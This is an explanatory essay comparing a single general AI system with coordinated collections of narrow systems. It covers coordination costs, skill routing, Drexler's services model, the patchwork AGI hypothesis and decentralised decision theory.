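# One general AI system compared with a coordinated collection of narrow ones: coordination costs, latency and shared representations

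## The question and the concepts it needs

A single artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a wide range of intellectual work, and so can several systems that are each good at part of it and combine their results. Whether the two arrangements differ in any important way is an old question in the theory of AI, and it has become a practical one now that developers routinely connect AI systems to each other. The question took its current form in a Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a general-purpose system able to do any task that humans can routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of systems that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and pass work to one another. The network would then have an ability that none of its systems has alone, and the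 question is how it would still differ from a single system with the same ability.

A company wants to build a chemical plant at a given site to make a solvent, and needs a plan that covers the reaction, the equipment and the loan. Suppose first that one general system does the whole job. It considers a high reactor pressure, because pressure raises the yield of this reaction. In the same stretch of reasoning, it takes into account that the vessel will need thicker walls, and that paying for the extra steel would require a larger loan than the bank will give. It therefore chooses a lower pressure.

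The job could instead go to separate systems for chemistry, engineering and finance. The chemistry system picks the high pressure and sends the figure to the engineering system, which designs the walls and sends a price to the finance system. The finance system rejects the price, and the rejection goes back to the chemistry system, possibly without the reason. The chemistry system then has to guess how much to lower the pressure. Suppose that after some rounds the three systems arrive at the same lower pressure and the same plan in every detail.

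If the two plans are identical, the difference may lie in the rounds, waiting and messages that the second plan took. That overhead could be enough for an engineer to choose between the systems. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) advises that a single AI agent is preferable where it solves a task as well as several, and that designers should add more agents only where the task requires them. It is harder to tell whether this overhead is the only difference, or whether another would appear on the next job.

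### Systems, agents and teams

A general system is a single system that performs well across most kinds of cognitive task, including new ones. A narrow system performs well only on a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the yield of a reaction. A collection is several separate systems whose combined outputs do work that none of them does alone. The definition of a general system requires both breadth and the ability to handle new tasks, and one does not guarantee the other. For example, a large collection of narrow systems might cover every task on a very long list and still fail at a task that is not on it.

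Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its context window is the most text it can take into account at once. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it reasons, uses tools such as a search engine, and acts on the results. Several agents that exchange messages while working on one task form a team. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, a team writes a financial report. The orchestrator sends one agent to find market news and company filings, a second agent extracts revenue and net income from the filings, a third runs code to analyse the trend, and the orchestrator writes the summary.

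The agents in such a team are usually general systems, even though their roles make them look narrow. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines an agent by a description of its role and instructions that govern how it reasons and responds. Neither limits what the underlying model can do. The "finance agent" in a typical experiment is a general language model with a finance label, and the same model would do chemistry if it were given a different label. We can therefore learn a good deal about coordination overhead from experiments on teams, but much less about what truly narrow systems could achieve.

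Two agents can be separate even if the same model runs both. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* explains that one agent has no access to the content of another's context, so that content must be sent whenever the other needs it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines a single-agent system as one with a single "reasoning locus" and a multi-agent system as one with several, which communicate by explicit messages. Designers accept this separation partly because context windows are finite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a job with hundreds of documents and reasoning steps soon exceeds what one agent can hold, whereas a team can spread the material over many windows while the orchestrator keeps only the high-level state. As a result, no single agent holds everything. In the plant example, the orchestrator would have the final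 pressure but perhaps none of the thirty pressures that the chemistry agent tried and dropped. Such details reach another agent only through a handoff, the passing of unfinished work from one part to another, usually as a written summary.

### Coordination and what it costs

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) gives the standard definition of coordination, "managing dependencies between activities", which comes from both organisation theory and computer science. The paper concludes that activities with no dependencies between them need no coordination. A decomposable task comes close to that condition because it splits into pieces that need little information from each other. Translating forty unrelated letters is decomposable, while designing the plant is at most slightly so.

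The plant contains every main type of dependency in their survey. The engineering work uses what the chemistry work produces. Both may need hours on the same simulator, which is a shared resource. Some deliveries have to arrive at the same time. Someone also had to divide the job into chemistry, engineering and finance, and may have divided it badly. These dependencies come from the plant rather than from how the designers are organized, so the single general system faces all of them too. It manages them within one process, while the collection has to manage them between several.

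Coordination cost is the time, computation and errors that a collection incurs because it has to do this. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* offers a formula for a team that solves a task $x$ in $T$ rounds:

$$C(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |y^{(t)}| + T \cdot c_{\text{sync}}$$

Here $|y^{(t)}|$ is the length of the message in round $t$, and $c_{\text{sync}}$ is a fixed overhead for keeping the agents synchronized. Five rounds, each with a 300-token message and 100 tokens of overhead, use 2,000 tokens. The formula is useful but leaves out errors. If the finance system rejects a price without giving the reason, the shorter message reduces the first term. The sum includes any extra rounds this omission causes, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting plant is worse.

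*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* assigns a single agent zero communication overhead, but adds that such an agent has limited capacity to split up a task or verify the result.

Much of the coordination cost depends on properties of the link between parts, including its bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of information that can pass between two parts per unit of time. Latency is the delay between one part sending something and another being able to act on it. People often confuse the two, but they vary independently. If the chemistry system sends its complete simulation records overnight, the link has high bandwidth and long latency. A link that carries only one-line alarms but delivers them at once has low bandwidth and short latency.

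The remaining property is a shared representation, an internal encoding that two parts both use, so that one can read the other's state without translation. A neural network, the kind of program that underlies a language model, stores the information it has computed about a reactor as long lists of numbers. Another network with a different encoding can't use those numbers, however fast they arrive, so the first has to convert its state into words or figures that both can process. Some of the content may be lost in the conversion.

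### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom approached the same question by asking what forms an intellect much greater than the human one could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes the three forms he identified. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, just as humans do tasks that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Their joint performance across many very general domains must far exceed that of any current cognitive system, according to *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum topic entry that reproduces Bostrom's definition.

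The question of one system against many arises for collective and quality superintelligence but not for speed alone, because a fast mind is still one mind. Bostrom held that a quality superintelligence might solve some problems that a loosely integrated collective of any size could not, especially problems with many interdependent parts and no steps that can be checked separately. He also held that as a collective's members become more integrated, it may become one unified intellect and therefore a quality superintelligence. These claims are easy to reconcile if integration is what the loose collective lacks, but harder if no amount of integration among mediocre parts would produce quality.

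*Superintelligence 5* also compares a collective with a speed superintelligence, a single system that thinks fast. The collective needs a task that can be split into parallel pieces, and it has more communication overhead, which suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence can do anything the collective can do, at least as well. The guide considers the objection that groups think more productively because their members have different knowledge and approaches. It replies that one fast system could take varied approaches at different times. That may be so, but it assumes that a single system can fully drop one approach before it takes up the next, which is not obvious.

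### Ngo's three cases and a fourth

"Several parts working together" is too broad a description, because it fits both the regions of one neural network and a firm. *AGIs as collectives*, a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, distinguishes three cases. In the first, developers train the modules of a single AGI together, end to end, on one objective. In the second, separate AI services call on each other to complete tasks, as in Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model. The third, which is the essay's main subject, is a "collective AGI", in which many AIs that are each generally intelligent work together much as people do.

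The members of a collective AGI are fairly similar and may even start out as copies. Each can fill several roles, while a module or service fills one. A central process trains modules on a single objective, but no such process trains the members of a collective AGI, which cooperate because each has an incentive to. Each member might also have its own large-scale goals, which Ngo does not expect modules or services to have.

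These cases differ in whether the parts are narrow or general and whether the link between them is tight or loose. Tightly linked parts can use each other's internal states, with high bandwidth, little delay and a shared representation, while loosely linked parts exchange finished messages. Ngo does not separately list general parts with a tight link, but allows for this combination by remarking that members of a collective could exchange data at an arbitrarily high rate.

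| | Tight link | Loose link |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow parts** | One plant-design system whose chemistry, engineering and finance modules learned together | A yield predictor, a pipe-stress program and a loan calculator that exchange files |
| **General parts** | General agents that read each other's internal states directly | A team of language-model agents that exchange written messages, or a human design firm |

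The original question compares a general system, which may or may not have recognisable modules, with narrow, loosely linked parts (top right of the table). Nearly all experiments instead compare one language-model agent with a team (bottom right). The table's columns differ in how the parts are linked and its rows differ in the kind of parts, so a comparison that changes both column and row cannot separate the two effects.

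### Where one system ends

The table depends on being able to count the systems. A commenter on *AGIs as collectives* doubts that this is always possible. The commenter accepts that some situations clearly involve one AI and others clearly involve a population, but thinks that many are a mixture. To sharpen the concept, the commenter proposes a test in which all the cables between two sets of computers are cut, so that no information can cross. If both sets still optimise, meaning that each still steers towards some goal, there was more than one AI.

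The test works well in extreme cases. If one neural network is split between its layers, neither half will design anything, whereas if a team of agents is split, both halves carry on, each with part of a plan. The test works less well for narrow services. A loan calculator on its own still answers questions about loans, but it does not steer towards anything, and it did not before the split either. Taken literally, the test does not count a collection of such services as several AIs, but hardly anyone would call it one AI either. Spare copies are also a problem, because the test counts a system that keeps a complete working duplicate of itself in a second building as two AIs.

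The same comment also suggests counting parts as separate AIs if they have different final goals, so that game theory (the mathematics of strategic conflict and cooperation) describes their dealings. For example, one piece of code might choose an action at random to stop another from predicting it. Identical copies with a common goal count as two AIs under the scissors criterion, but the game-theory criterion gives no reason to count more than one, because there is no conflict between them.

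Engineers have already built systems on the border between one system and several. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which covers how agents could exchange internal states instead of text, describes Latent Agents, whose developers trained a debate among several agents into a single model. The debaters are no longer joined by a link that could be cut, but each still has a separate region of the model's internal space. *Beyond tokens* places the boundary where state leaves one model and enters another. State inside a model needs no network format, while state passed between agents needs version numbers, access control and compatibility checks. This boundary is sensible for someone building the interface, but it depends on the design, so a designer could move it.

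### The thesis and two rival answers

If the number of systems depends on where the designer put the interfaces, then a general system and a collection of narrow ones may differ only by degree. The thesis to examine is that the difference depends entirely on how much information the parts can send each other, how long they wait for it, and how similarly they encode the world. If all three improved enough, no difference would remain. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) supports part of this thesis by proving that a team can simulate any single agent as the bandwidth between its workers grows without bound. But the team and the single agent in that proof are built from the same basic kind of agent, so the result does not show that narrow parts could do the same. Tomašev and colleagues add that digital agents can communicate at very high bandwidth and may be copies of one model, which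 human organisations cannot match.

A rival answer is that goals matter more. If the chemistry system aims for yield and the finance system for a small loan, full and instant access to each other's state would show them exactly how much they disagree but would not resolve the disagreement. Malone and Crowston regarded incentives as mainly a human difficulty because, they argued, a programmer completely controls the incentives of a program module. This reasoning does not apply to Ngo's collective, whose members acquire their goals individually and may have conflicting aims. Ngo thinks such a collective would probably pursue goals less strongly than a single AGI of equal intelligence, but allows that competition between members could have the opposite effect.

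The other rival answer is about new tasks. Suppose surveyors find a protected bat on the building site, and the permit now depends on a plan for moving the colony. A general system can, by definition, make a reasonable attempt at this. The collection has parts for chemistry, engineering and finance, and improving the links among them will not supply knowledge of bats. Something in the collection, or someone outside it, has to detect that no part covers the task, then find or build one that does. A team of language-model agents would hardly face this problem because every member is already general, so experiments on such teams leave this answer almost untested.

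## Building general ability out of narrow parts

A fixed set of chemistry, engineering and finance systems could not handle the protected bats, but a collection can grow. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed adding a part that builds new parts. He argued that people want AI to provide services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every skill. Meeting a general demand for new services takes a general ability to add skills, and Drexler locates generality in that ability. The usual picture of AGI has one agent learning new skills out of sight, whereas the services model makes development a separate, visible service whose products don't have to change themselves.

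### Knowledge in clusters

People can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel because, according to Drexler, many blocks of specialised knowledge depend very little on one another. For the same reason, a developer can train a yield predictor and a loan calculator at the same time. Drexler thinks daily work divides in a similar way. In his example, the information needed to manage a chemical-processing system overlaps only a little with what chemists or accountants handle within their fields. He maintains that merging those fields would therefore bring little benefit, even without human limits on bandwidth.

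If he is right, poor links do little harm to a collection of narrow systems, because little information has to cross them. The plant from the previous section partly supports his view. The chemistry system may hold thousands of facts about the reaction, but the engineering system may need only the pressure, the temperature and how corrosive the mixture is. But the finance system's reason for rejecting the price was also a small piece of information, and the chemistry system never received it and had to guess. Exchanging a small amount of information takes little effort only if the systems can identify which facts to send.

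Drexler argues that a developer who trains one opaque system to run the whole project only reproduces the division of labour inside that system, where it is harder to see. The project still involves chemistry and finance, so the system must do both internally. He mentions mixture-of-experts models, single networks in which specialised sub-networks form during training, as a case where this division arose spontaneously.

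This is a good reason to expect structure inside a general system, but not to expect any particular kind of link between its parts. Parts of one network can share an encoding and divide the work differently for each task, whereas a firm that buys a yield predictor gets the division of work that its maker chose.

### Sending a task to the nearest service

A collection also needs a way to decide which part gets which task. Drexler's mechanism relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to things so that similar things get similar lists. Developers would train one space for tasks and services together. Each service $i$ has a stored vector $k_i$, and a new task becomes a vector $q$. The system then computes the cosine similarity between the task and each service:

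$$\text{sim}(q, k_i) = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k_i \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 for two random vectors in a space with many dimensions. The task goes to the service whose vector gives the highest value. The vectors could encode the subject of a task, the kind of output it needs and conditions such as how fast the answer must come. The search takes little compute. Drexler cites an algorithm that found 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds. The retailer Alibaba was already using it to recommend products.

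Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a task that no service can do falls into a gap. Metalearning systems act as a backstop by training new services on demand. AI research and development systems back these up in turn, searching through network designs, training methods and data. Each layer covers more tasks than the one before it, but costs more and takes longer. Drexler concludes that a collection extended in this way would already be a general artificial intelligence, without being a single agent.

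### Wrong matches, straddling tasks and gaps

A toy space with three axes (chemistry, finance and ecology) shows how the matching can fail. The chemistry service is at (1, 0, 0), the finance service is at (0, 1, 0), and there is no ecology service. The question of whether a better catalyst justifies a larger loan is at about (0.71, 0.71, 0). It scores 0.71 with both services, but each has only half of the knowledge needed to answer it. The plan for the bats might be at (0.05, 0.14, 0.99), with a small finance component because the permit costs money. Its nearest service is finance, at 0.14. A nearest-neighbour search always returns a neighbour, so the designers must add a cut-off score below which the system reports a gap. If the cut-off is too low, the system sends the bat plan to the finance service, and if it is too high, the system builds services that it already has.

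In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of matching on a library of about 80,000 skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that a general language model opens when a task calls for it. Because skills are not narrow systems, the experiment tests how well a collection can find the right part, but not what narrow parts can do. One small network picked the 20 skills nearest to each task, and another ranked them. Across 75 tasks, the top-ranked skill was one the task needed 74% of the time.

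Matching was much less accurate for tasks that needed several skills. The top ten results included the right skill for 87.5% of tasks that needed only one, but held the complete set for only 35% of tasks that needed several. Accuracy also depended heavily on how much of each skill's text the networks were given. The median description of a skill had 21 words, while the median full text had 704. When Zheng and colleagues hid the full text from several standard matching systems, accuracy fell by 37 to 44 percentage points, so a short description is evidently a poor basis for matching.

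Four coding agents then attempted the tasks. On average they solved 15% without skills, 33% with the right skills and 28% with the router's first choice, so imperfect matching lost them a little under a third of the possible gain. The loss from a single bad match can be larger, since according to *The Router Within* (2026) an ill-suited skill leaves an agent worse off than no skill at all.

Filling a gap also takes time. Drexler accepts that a service-building service needs data and computation before its first use. For the bats, it would have to find records of earlier relocations, train a model on them and test it while the permit office waits. Filling a gap is far quicker if the new part is only a text. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, cite a count of publicly listed skills that rose from 2,179 to 40,285 within twenty days in early 2026. But a text about moving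 bats is useful only because a general model reads it, so a collection of truly narrow parts wouldn't gain this speed.

### Folding a team into one agent

The problem of choosing a part also arises inside a single agent. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (January 2026) examines whether a designer can turn a team of agents into one agent with a library of skills, a procedure it calls compilation. The designer breaks each agent's role description into separate capabilities and writes each one up as a skill, with a short description, instructions and, if needed, an external tool. The old handoffs become part of the instructions, so each skill produces its output in the form the next one expects.

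Compilation preserves what the team does only if the agents could have taken turns without losing information, had no private knowledge and all ran on the same model. A pipeline of agents meets these conditions, and so does a writer who revises after each round of criticism. A debate between opponents does not, and neither does a set of independent attempts from which someone picks the best. The study compiled three small teams, each with three or four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so that one call to the model replaced three or four:

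| Task | Team's accuracy | Single agent's accuracy | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 56% | 29% |
| Writing Python code | 100% | 100% | 47% | 59% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 84% | 88% | 58% | 61% |

The perfect scores for code mean little because the test checked only that the programs were valid Python, not that they worked. The other two rows are more informative. They suggest that a small team uses about half its tokens to repeat the task and intermediate results to its own members, with little or no gain in accuracy. The single agent saves most of those tokens, but it has to find the right skill.

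### How selection changes as the library grows

With three or four skills, selection is trivial. The study therefore built synthetic libraries of up to 200 skills and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to name the right one for each task. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% with 200. A simple curve fits the results for both models closely:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (n/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

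Here $n$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a small library, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. Accuracy halved at 80 to 95 skills for both models. With $\alpha = 0.97$, $\kappa = 90$ and $\gamma = 1.7$, which are close to the fitted values, the curve gives an accuracy of 90% for 20 skills, 71% for 50, 44% for 100 and 20% for 200. The study describes the pattern as a phase transition, but these numbers look more like a gradual decline than a sudden drop.

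Similarity between skills reduced accuracy more than the number of skills did. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly distinct skills, but accuracy dropped by 18 to 30 points when the 20 consisted of ten similar pairs, such as a skill for adding numbers and another for averaging them. Instruction length made no clear difference. A collection with one chemistry service and one finance service would thus be easy to manage, while one with forty competing pipe-stress programs would not, even if it had no more parts overall.

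Choosing skills in two steps recovered much of the loss. The study sorted 120 skills into 40 groups of three near-synonyms and had the model choose a group, then a skill. GPT-4o-mini improved from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o from about 63% to about 72%. Every skill in these libraries had one obvious group. Real libraries include skills that could belong to several groups, so they would probably gain less.

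Both models were old by the time of the study, and newer ones more often fail by opening no skill than by opening a wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave three open-weight models from 2026 a set of 82 practical tasks. The right skills were always available, along with up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. The models opened 74% of the right skills when there were no irrelevant ones, but only 27% when there were 1,000, and in about half of those runs they opened no skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same pattern, although most of the decline in performance had occurred by the time the library had ten skills. The January study could not have detected failures to open a skill because it required the models to name one every time.

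The newer models could still recognise the right skills when Liu and colleagues asked them only to choose, without doing the task. They found 74% of the right skills among 1,000 irrelevant ones. They struggled when they had to choose skills and do the task at once. On ten of the tasks, replacing the irrelevant entries with blanks of about the same length raised the share of right skills that the models opened from 19% to 64%, so the length of the list was not the main cause of the difficulty.

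These results support Drexler's view in one respect, since they suggest that dispatching tasks is a distinct job that a separate service does better. The separate step also takes little time. Choosing skills this way took a median of 19 seconds with 1,000 irrelevant skills present, while a whole run without the step took 17 minutes on average. But a dispatcher that chooses only at the start will miss a need that arises partway through, such as the bats.

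In a small test, the share of the right skills that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81% to 31%, but its task success rate fell only from 65% to 62%. A general model that fails to find the right instructions can often work out a solution for itself. A loan calculator given the wrong task can't, so errors in matching tasks to systems should hurt a collection of narrow systems considerably more than they hurt general agents like the one tested.

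### How broad each service should be

The tiles in Drexler's picture can be any size, and much of the dispute with his critics is about how large they would have to be. Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), argued that many complex tasks don't split into separable pieces. His example was writing the essay itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression drew on broad background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how a service that understood the ideas would pass such an impression to a service that wrote the essay.

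Ngo argues that having a single broad service do both would not remove the difficulty, because it is harder to ensure that a more powerful service is safe, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He added that people use much the same mental faculties for most of their work. If a hundred services all need to read, plan and calculate, it would be more efficient to build those faculties once.

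Ngo objected to modules whose roles and interfaces people must specify, or at least understand, because training tends to find better ones. He did not deny that a general system may have modules. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes a similar objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expected a monolithic agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one. Hanson disagreed, replying that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure and that much larger ones will need more.

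Hanson reads the disagreement as one about "lumps", sets of tasks that would become much less efficient if they were divided among several services. He borrows a rule from the economics of firms, that a firm should keep together the work that needs tight coordination and buy the rest. For the plant, this would put the reactor pressure and the wall thickness in one service and leave the loan to another. The rule sensibly makes the right breadth of a service depend on coordination costs. But the designers have to know in advance which decisions are tightly connected, and the plant example was difficult because the size of the loan turned out to limit the pressure.

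Ngo's remaining objection is that an overseer able to combine the services for any new task looks a lot like the general agent it was supposed to replace, because it needs a broad understanding of the world and must follow long plans. Ngo expected Drexler to say that the overseer would itself consist of narrower services, and replied that the question would then be how well such an overseer could compete.

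Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a router with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to choose the best skill from a list. It did so 74% of the time, compared with at most 67% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller general models. A narrow model can therefore handle picking from a list, but the router did not have to recognize when the list had no suitable skill and the plan had to change.

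### Foundation models and the cost of learning

Drexler wrote just before the rise of foundation models, large models that developers train once on very varied data and then adapt to many tasks. They are the basis of the most damaging later objection to his argument. Suppose that training a separate model costs $c$ for each of $N$ tasks. A foundation model costs $F$ once and then $a$ for each adaptation. The separate models cost $Nc$ in total and the shared route costs $F + Na$, so the shared route is cheaper whenever

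$$N > \frac{F}{c - a}$$

If $c$ is 100, $F$ is 1,000 and $a$ is 1, the foundation model is cheaper than separate narrow systems once there are at least eleven tasks. For a thousand tasks, it costs 2,000 instead of 100,000. This gives developers a strong reason to build a general system first, even if they only want to sell narrow services.

The objection also weakens the claim about clusters. If blocks of knowledge had little in common, training on them together would save little, and $a$ would be nearly as large as $c$. In practice, adapting a foundation model takes few resources, apparently because contracts, chemistry papers and program code have a lot in common despite their different subjects. Ngo anticipated this with the point about shared faculties.

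Specialisation still has a role because, even after training, a large general model costs more to run than a small one. A company that translates millions of sentences a day therefore has good reason to use a small model that can only translate. Such a model is often made by shrinking or fine-tuning a general one, so the narrow parts of a collection may have a general model's flaws as well as its knowledge. Drexler's service for building new services would most likely also be a general model. His collection could then cover any task, but it would no longer be an example of general ability built from narrow parts.

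### Testing the doubt about single-system generalization

Drexler expected diminishing returns from attempts to make one system cover the full diversity of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean on that scale. This was a reasonable view of the field in 2019. As he pointed out, separate networks recognised faces, classified images, played Go and translated languages.

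By late 2026, one general model can answer legal questions, describe photographs, translate, write software and prove theorems, a range that some doubted a single system could cover. In mathematics, the balance shifted from narrow systems to general ones within a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for formal proof and geometry. A year later, general-purpose language models reached the gold-medal standard.

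His expectation of diminishing returns has been somewhat more accurate. Chess and Go engines still outplay every general language model, and purpose-built networks lead in predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather. These fields have an exact measure of success and large amounts of data in an unusual format, so systems designed for one purpose have an advantage. A general model can also call a chess engine as a tool. Together they form a collection with one general part and one narrow part, which plays better chess than the general model alone and does far more than the engine alone.

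Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system of specialists can escape constraints that a single learner faces, because each specialist can have built-in assumptions suited to its own kind of problem. This advantage depends on something that can divide a new task into suitable pieces, so they have to assume an overseer, as Drexler does.

*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) goes further and maintains that an "archipelago" of millions of isolated expert modules would count as general intelligence even if nothing unified them. It argues that human expertise is itself a set of separate skills, and that a stricter standard would exclude most human achievement. That use of the term is defensible, but the definition adopted here includes new tasks, so an archipelago is general only if something can build new modules for tasks the existing ones can't handle.

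### The patchwork hypothesis

Drexler mostly had planned development in mind, but Tomašev and colleagues describe how a collection might become general without anyone planning it. In their patchwork, agents pass each task to the agent best suited to it, and several agents divide or restate a task that none can do alone. This requires agents to find each other and understand each other's requests, which standard protocols make easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers describe their skills and exchange tasks.

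The hypothesis depends on how much work it takes to connect two agents. As long as each connection takes days of engineering, the network stays sparse and its skills stay separate. If standards reduce that work to almost nothing, the network could become dense very quickly. Tomašev and colleagues consider both a gradual transition, in which skills accumulate, and a sudden one, in which someone introduces a better orchestrator that finds combinations that were already possible. People could also fill some of the gaps by doing narrow jobs for the agents.

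Because nobody would announce the arrival of such a system, the paper suggests watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general.

Part of the case for a patchwork is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues argued that no individual model came close to covering the full range of human abilities, and noted that most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The broader each agent becomes, the less a network of them can add. Their economic argument has held up better: a frontier model is too expensive for most simple jobs, so cheaper specialists will find buyers. But low prices only explain why people would build the collection. Cheap delegation doesn't show that the collection could do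 anything its best member can't, because a protocol can only help an agent find a skill that already exists somewhere in the network.

### When better coordination is enough

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models the sudden transition mathematically. Agents meet in pairs, and each can go ahead or defer. If both go ahead, each loses 1, and if both defer, each gains 3. If only one goes ahead, that agent gains 6 and the other gains 2, an average of 4. Without roles, an agent whose partner defers is tempted to go ahead and collect 6, so self-interested agents end up choosing at random, which earns them 2.5 on average. A reliable division into leaders and followers therefore adds an average of 1.5 per agent in each encounter.

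The agents start out alike. Each carries a record of its past actions, which its partner can read with some noise, and goes ahead if its own record looks more like a leader's than its partner's does. Going ahead then makes the record look still more like a leader's. For one kind of encounter with a standard weight, this feedback sustains roles only if

$$\Lambda = \frac{2\beta}{\gamma} \cdot \eta \cdot \frac{1 - \rho}{\sigma} > 1$$

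The ratio $\beta/\gamma$ compares how strongly actions mark the record with how fast the record fades. An agent's skill at drawing conclusions from what it reads is $\eta$, the noise in the reading is $\sigma$, and the correlation between the records of matched partners is $\rho$.

Suppose $\beta/\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are 1 and $\eta$ is 0.4, roughly the value for an agent that reads its partner's record once. If the platform pairs agents at random, $\rho$ is 0 and $\Lambda$ is 0.8, so any roles fade. If the platform pairs each agent with its opposite, $\rho$ is −1 and $\Lambda$ rises to 1.6, so roles form and persist. Puelma Touzel points out that tests of individual agents would miss this transition because the agents themselves haven't changed.

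Better matching can't compensate for agents that are too weak. With $\eta$ at 0.2, even perfect pairing gives only 0.8. Puelma Touzel calls this limit a cognitive floor, below which no orchestration can sustain roles. The name is a little misleading, because the floor depends on the channel as well as on the agents. If the platform halved the noise, the same agents would reach 1.6.

The model gives the patchwork hypothesis a mechanism, supported so far by theory and simulation. The mechanism divides labour among agents whose skills never differ. It explains how a group could suddenly start to use its abilities well, but not how narrow systems could acquire an ability that none of them has. Changing $\rho$ or $\sigma$ would not supply missing knowledge, such as how the plant's designers should move a colony of bats.

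## When a team is equivalent to a single agent, and what happens when goals differ

Even if a team's members have all the knowledge a job needs, the team may not be able to do everything a single agent in its place could. Decision theorists have found that this depends on what the members can tell each other and whether they want the same thing.

### A decision problem for several agents

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, introduced it to describe several agents that act in one world while each sees only part of it. For $m$ agents, the model consists of:

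- a set $S$ of possible states of the world
- for each agent $i$, a set $A_i$ of actions and a set $\Omega_i$ of observations
- the probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take these actions
- the probability $O(o_1, \dots, o_m \mid a_1, \dots, a_m, s')$ that the agents then make these observations
- a single reward $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ for the whole team
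- a number of steps $T$

Each agent follows a policy $\delta_i$, a rule that gives an action for every possible sequence of that agent's own observations. The problem is to find the policies that maximise the expected total reward:

$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m} \; E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{m,t})\right]$$

In the plant example, the state includes the true behaviour of the reaction, the price of steel and the bank's limit. The chemistry agent observes test results, the finance agent observes letters from the bank, and the reward is the value of the finished plan. The agents share this single reward, so they cannot disagree about what a good plan is. The problem is still hard because each agent has to act on its own observations.

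Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best policies for two or more agents is NEXP-complete. For one agent with an incomplete view of the world, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, and the exact methods for the one-agent problem take exponential time in the worst case. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm and most likely take doubly exponential time to solve.

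The proof relies on a puzzle in which a large grid must be filled with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The agents incur a penalty if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't match for neighbouring squares. Since neither knows which square the other has, they are sure to avoid the penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. Twenty bits can specify any square in a grid of about a million squares, and each further bit doubles the grid, so a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would only need to agree on tiles for those two.

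Bernstein and colleagues let one planner write both policies in advance, so the difficulty comes from the agents having to carry out the plan separately, with neither agent knowing what the other has seen.

### What free communication changes

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) adds messages to the model. After each observation, every agent can send a message to the others before anyone acts. Pynadath and Tambe proved that if sending messages carries no penalty and messages can express everything an agent observes, no team can do better than one whose members always report everything. A team with full reporting can match any team whose members withhold some observations, because each member can work out what it would have known without the full reports and act accordingly.

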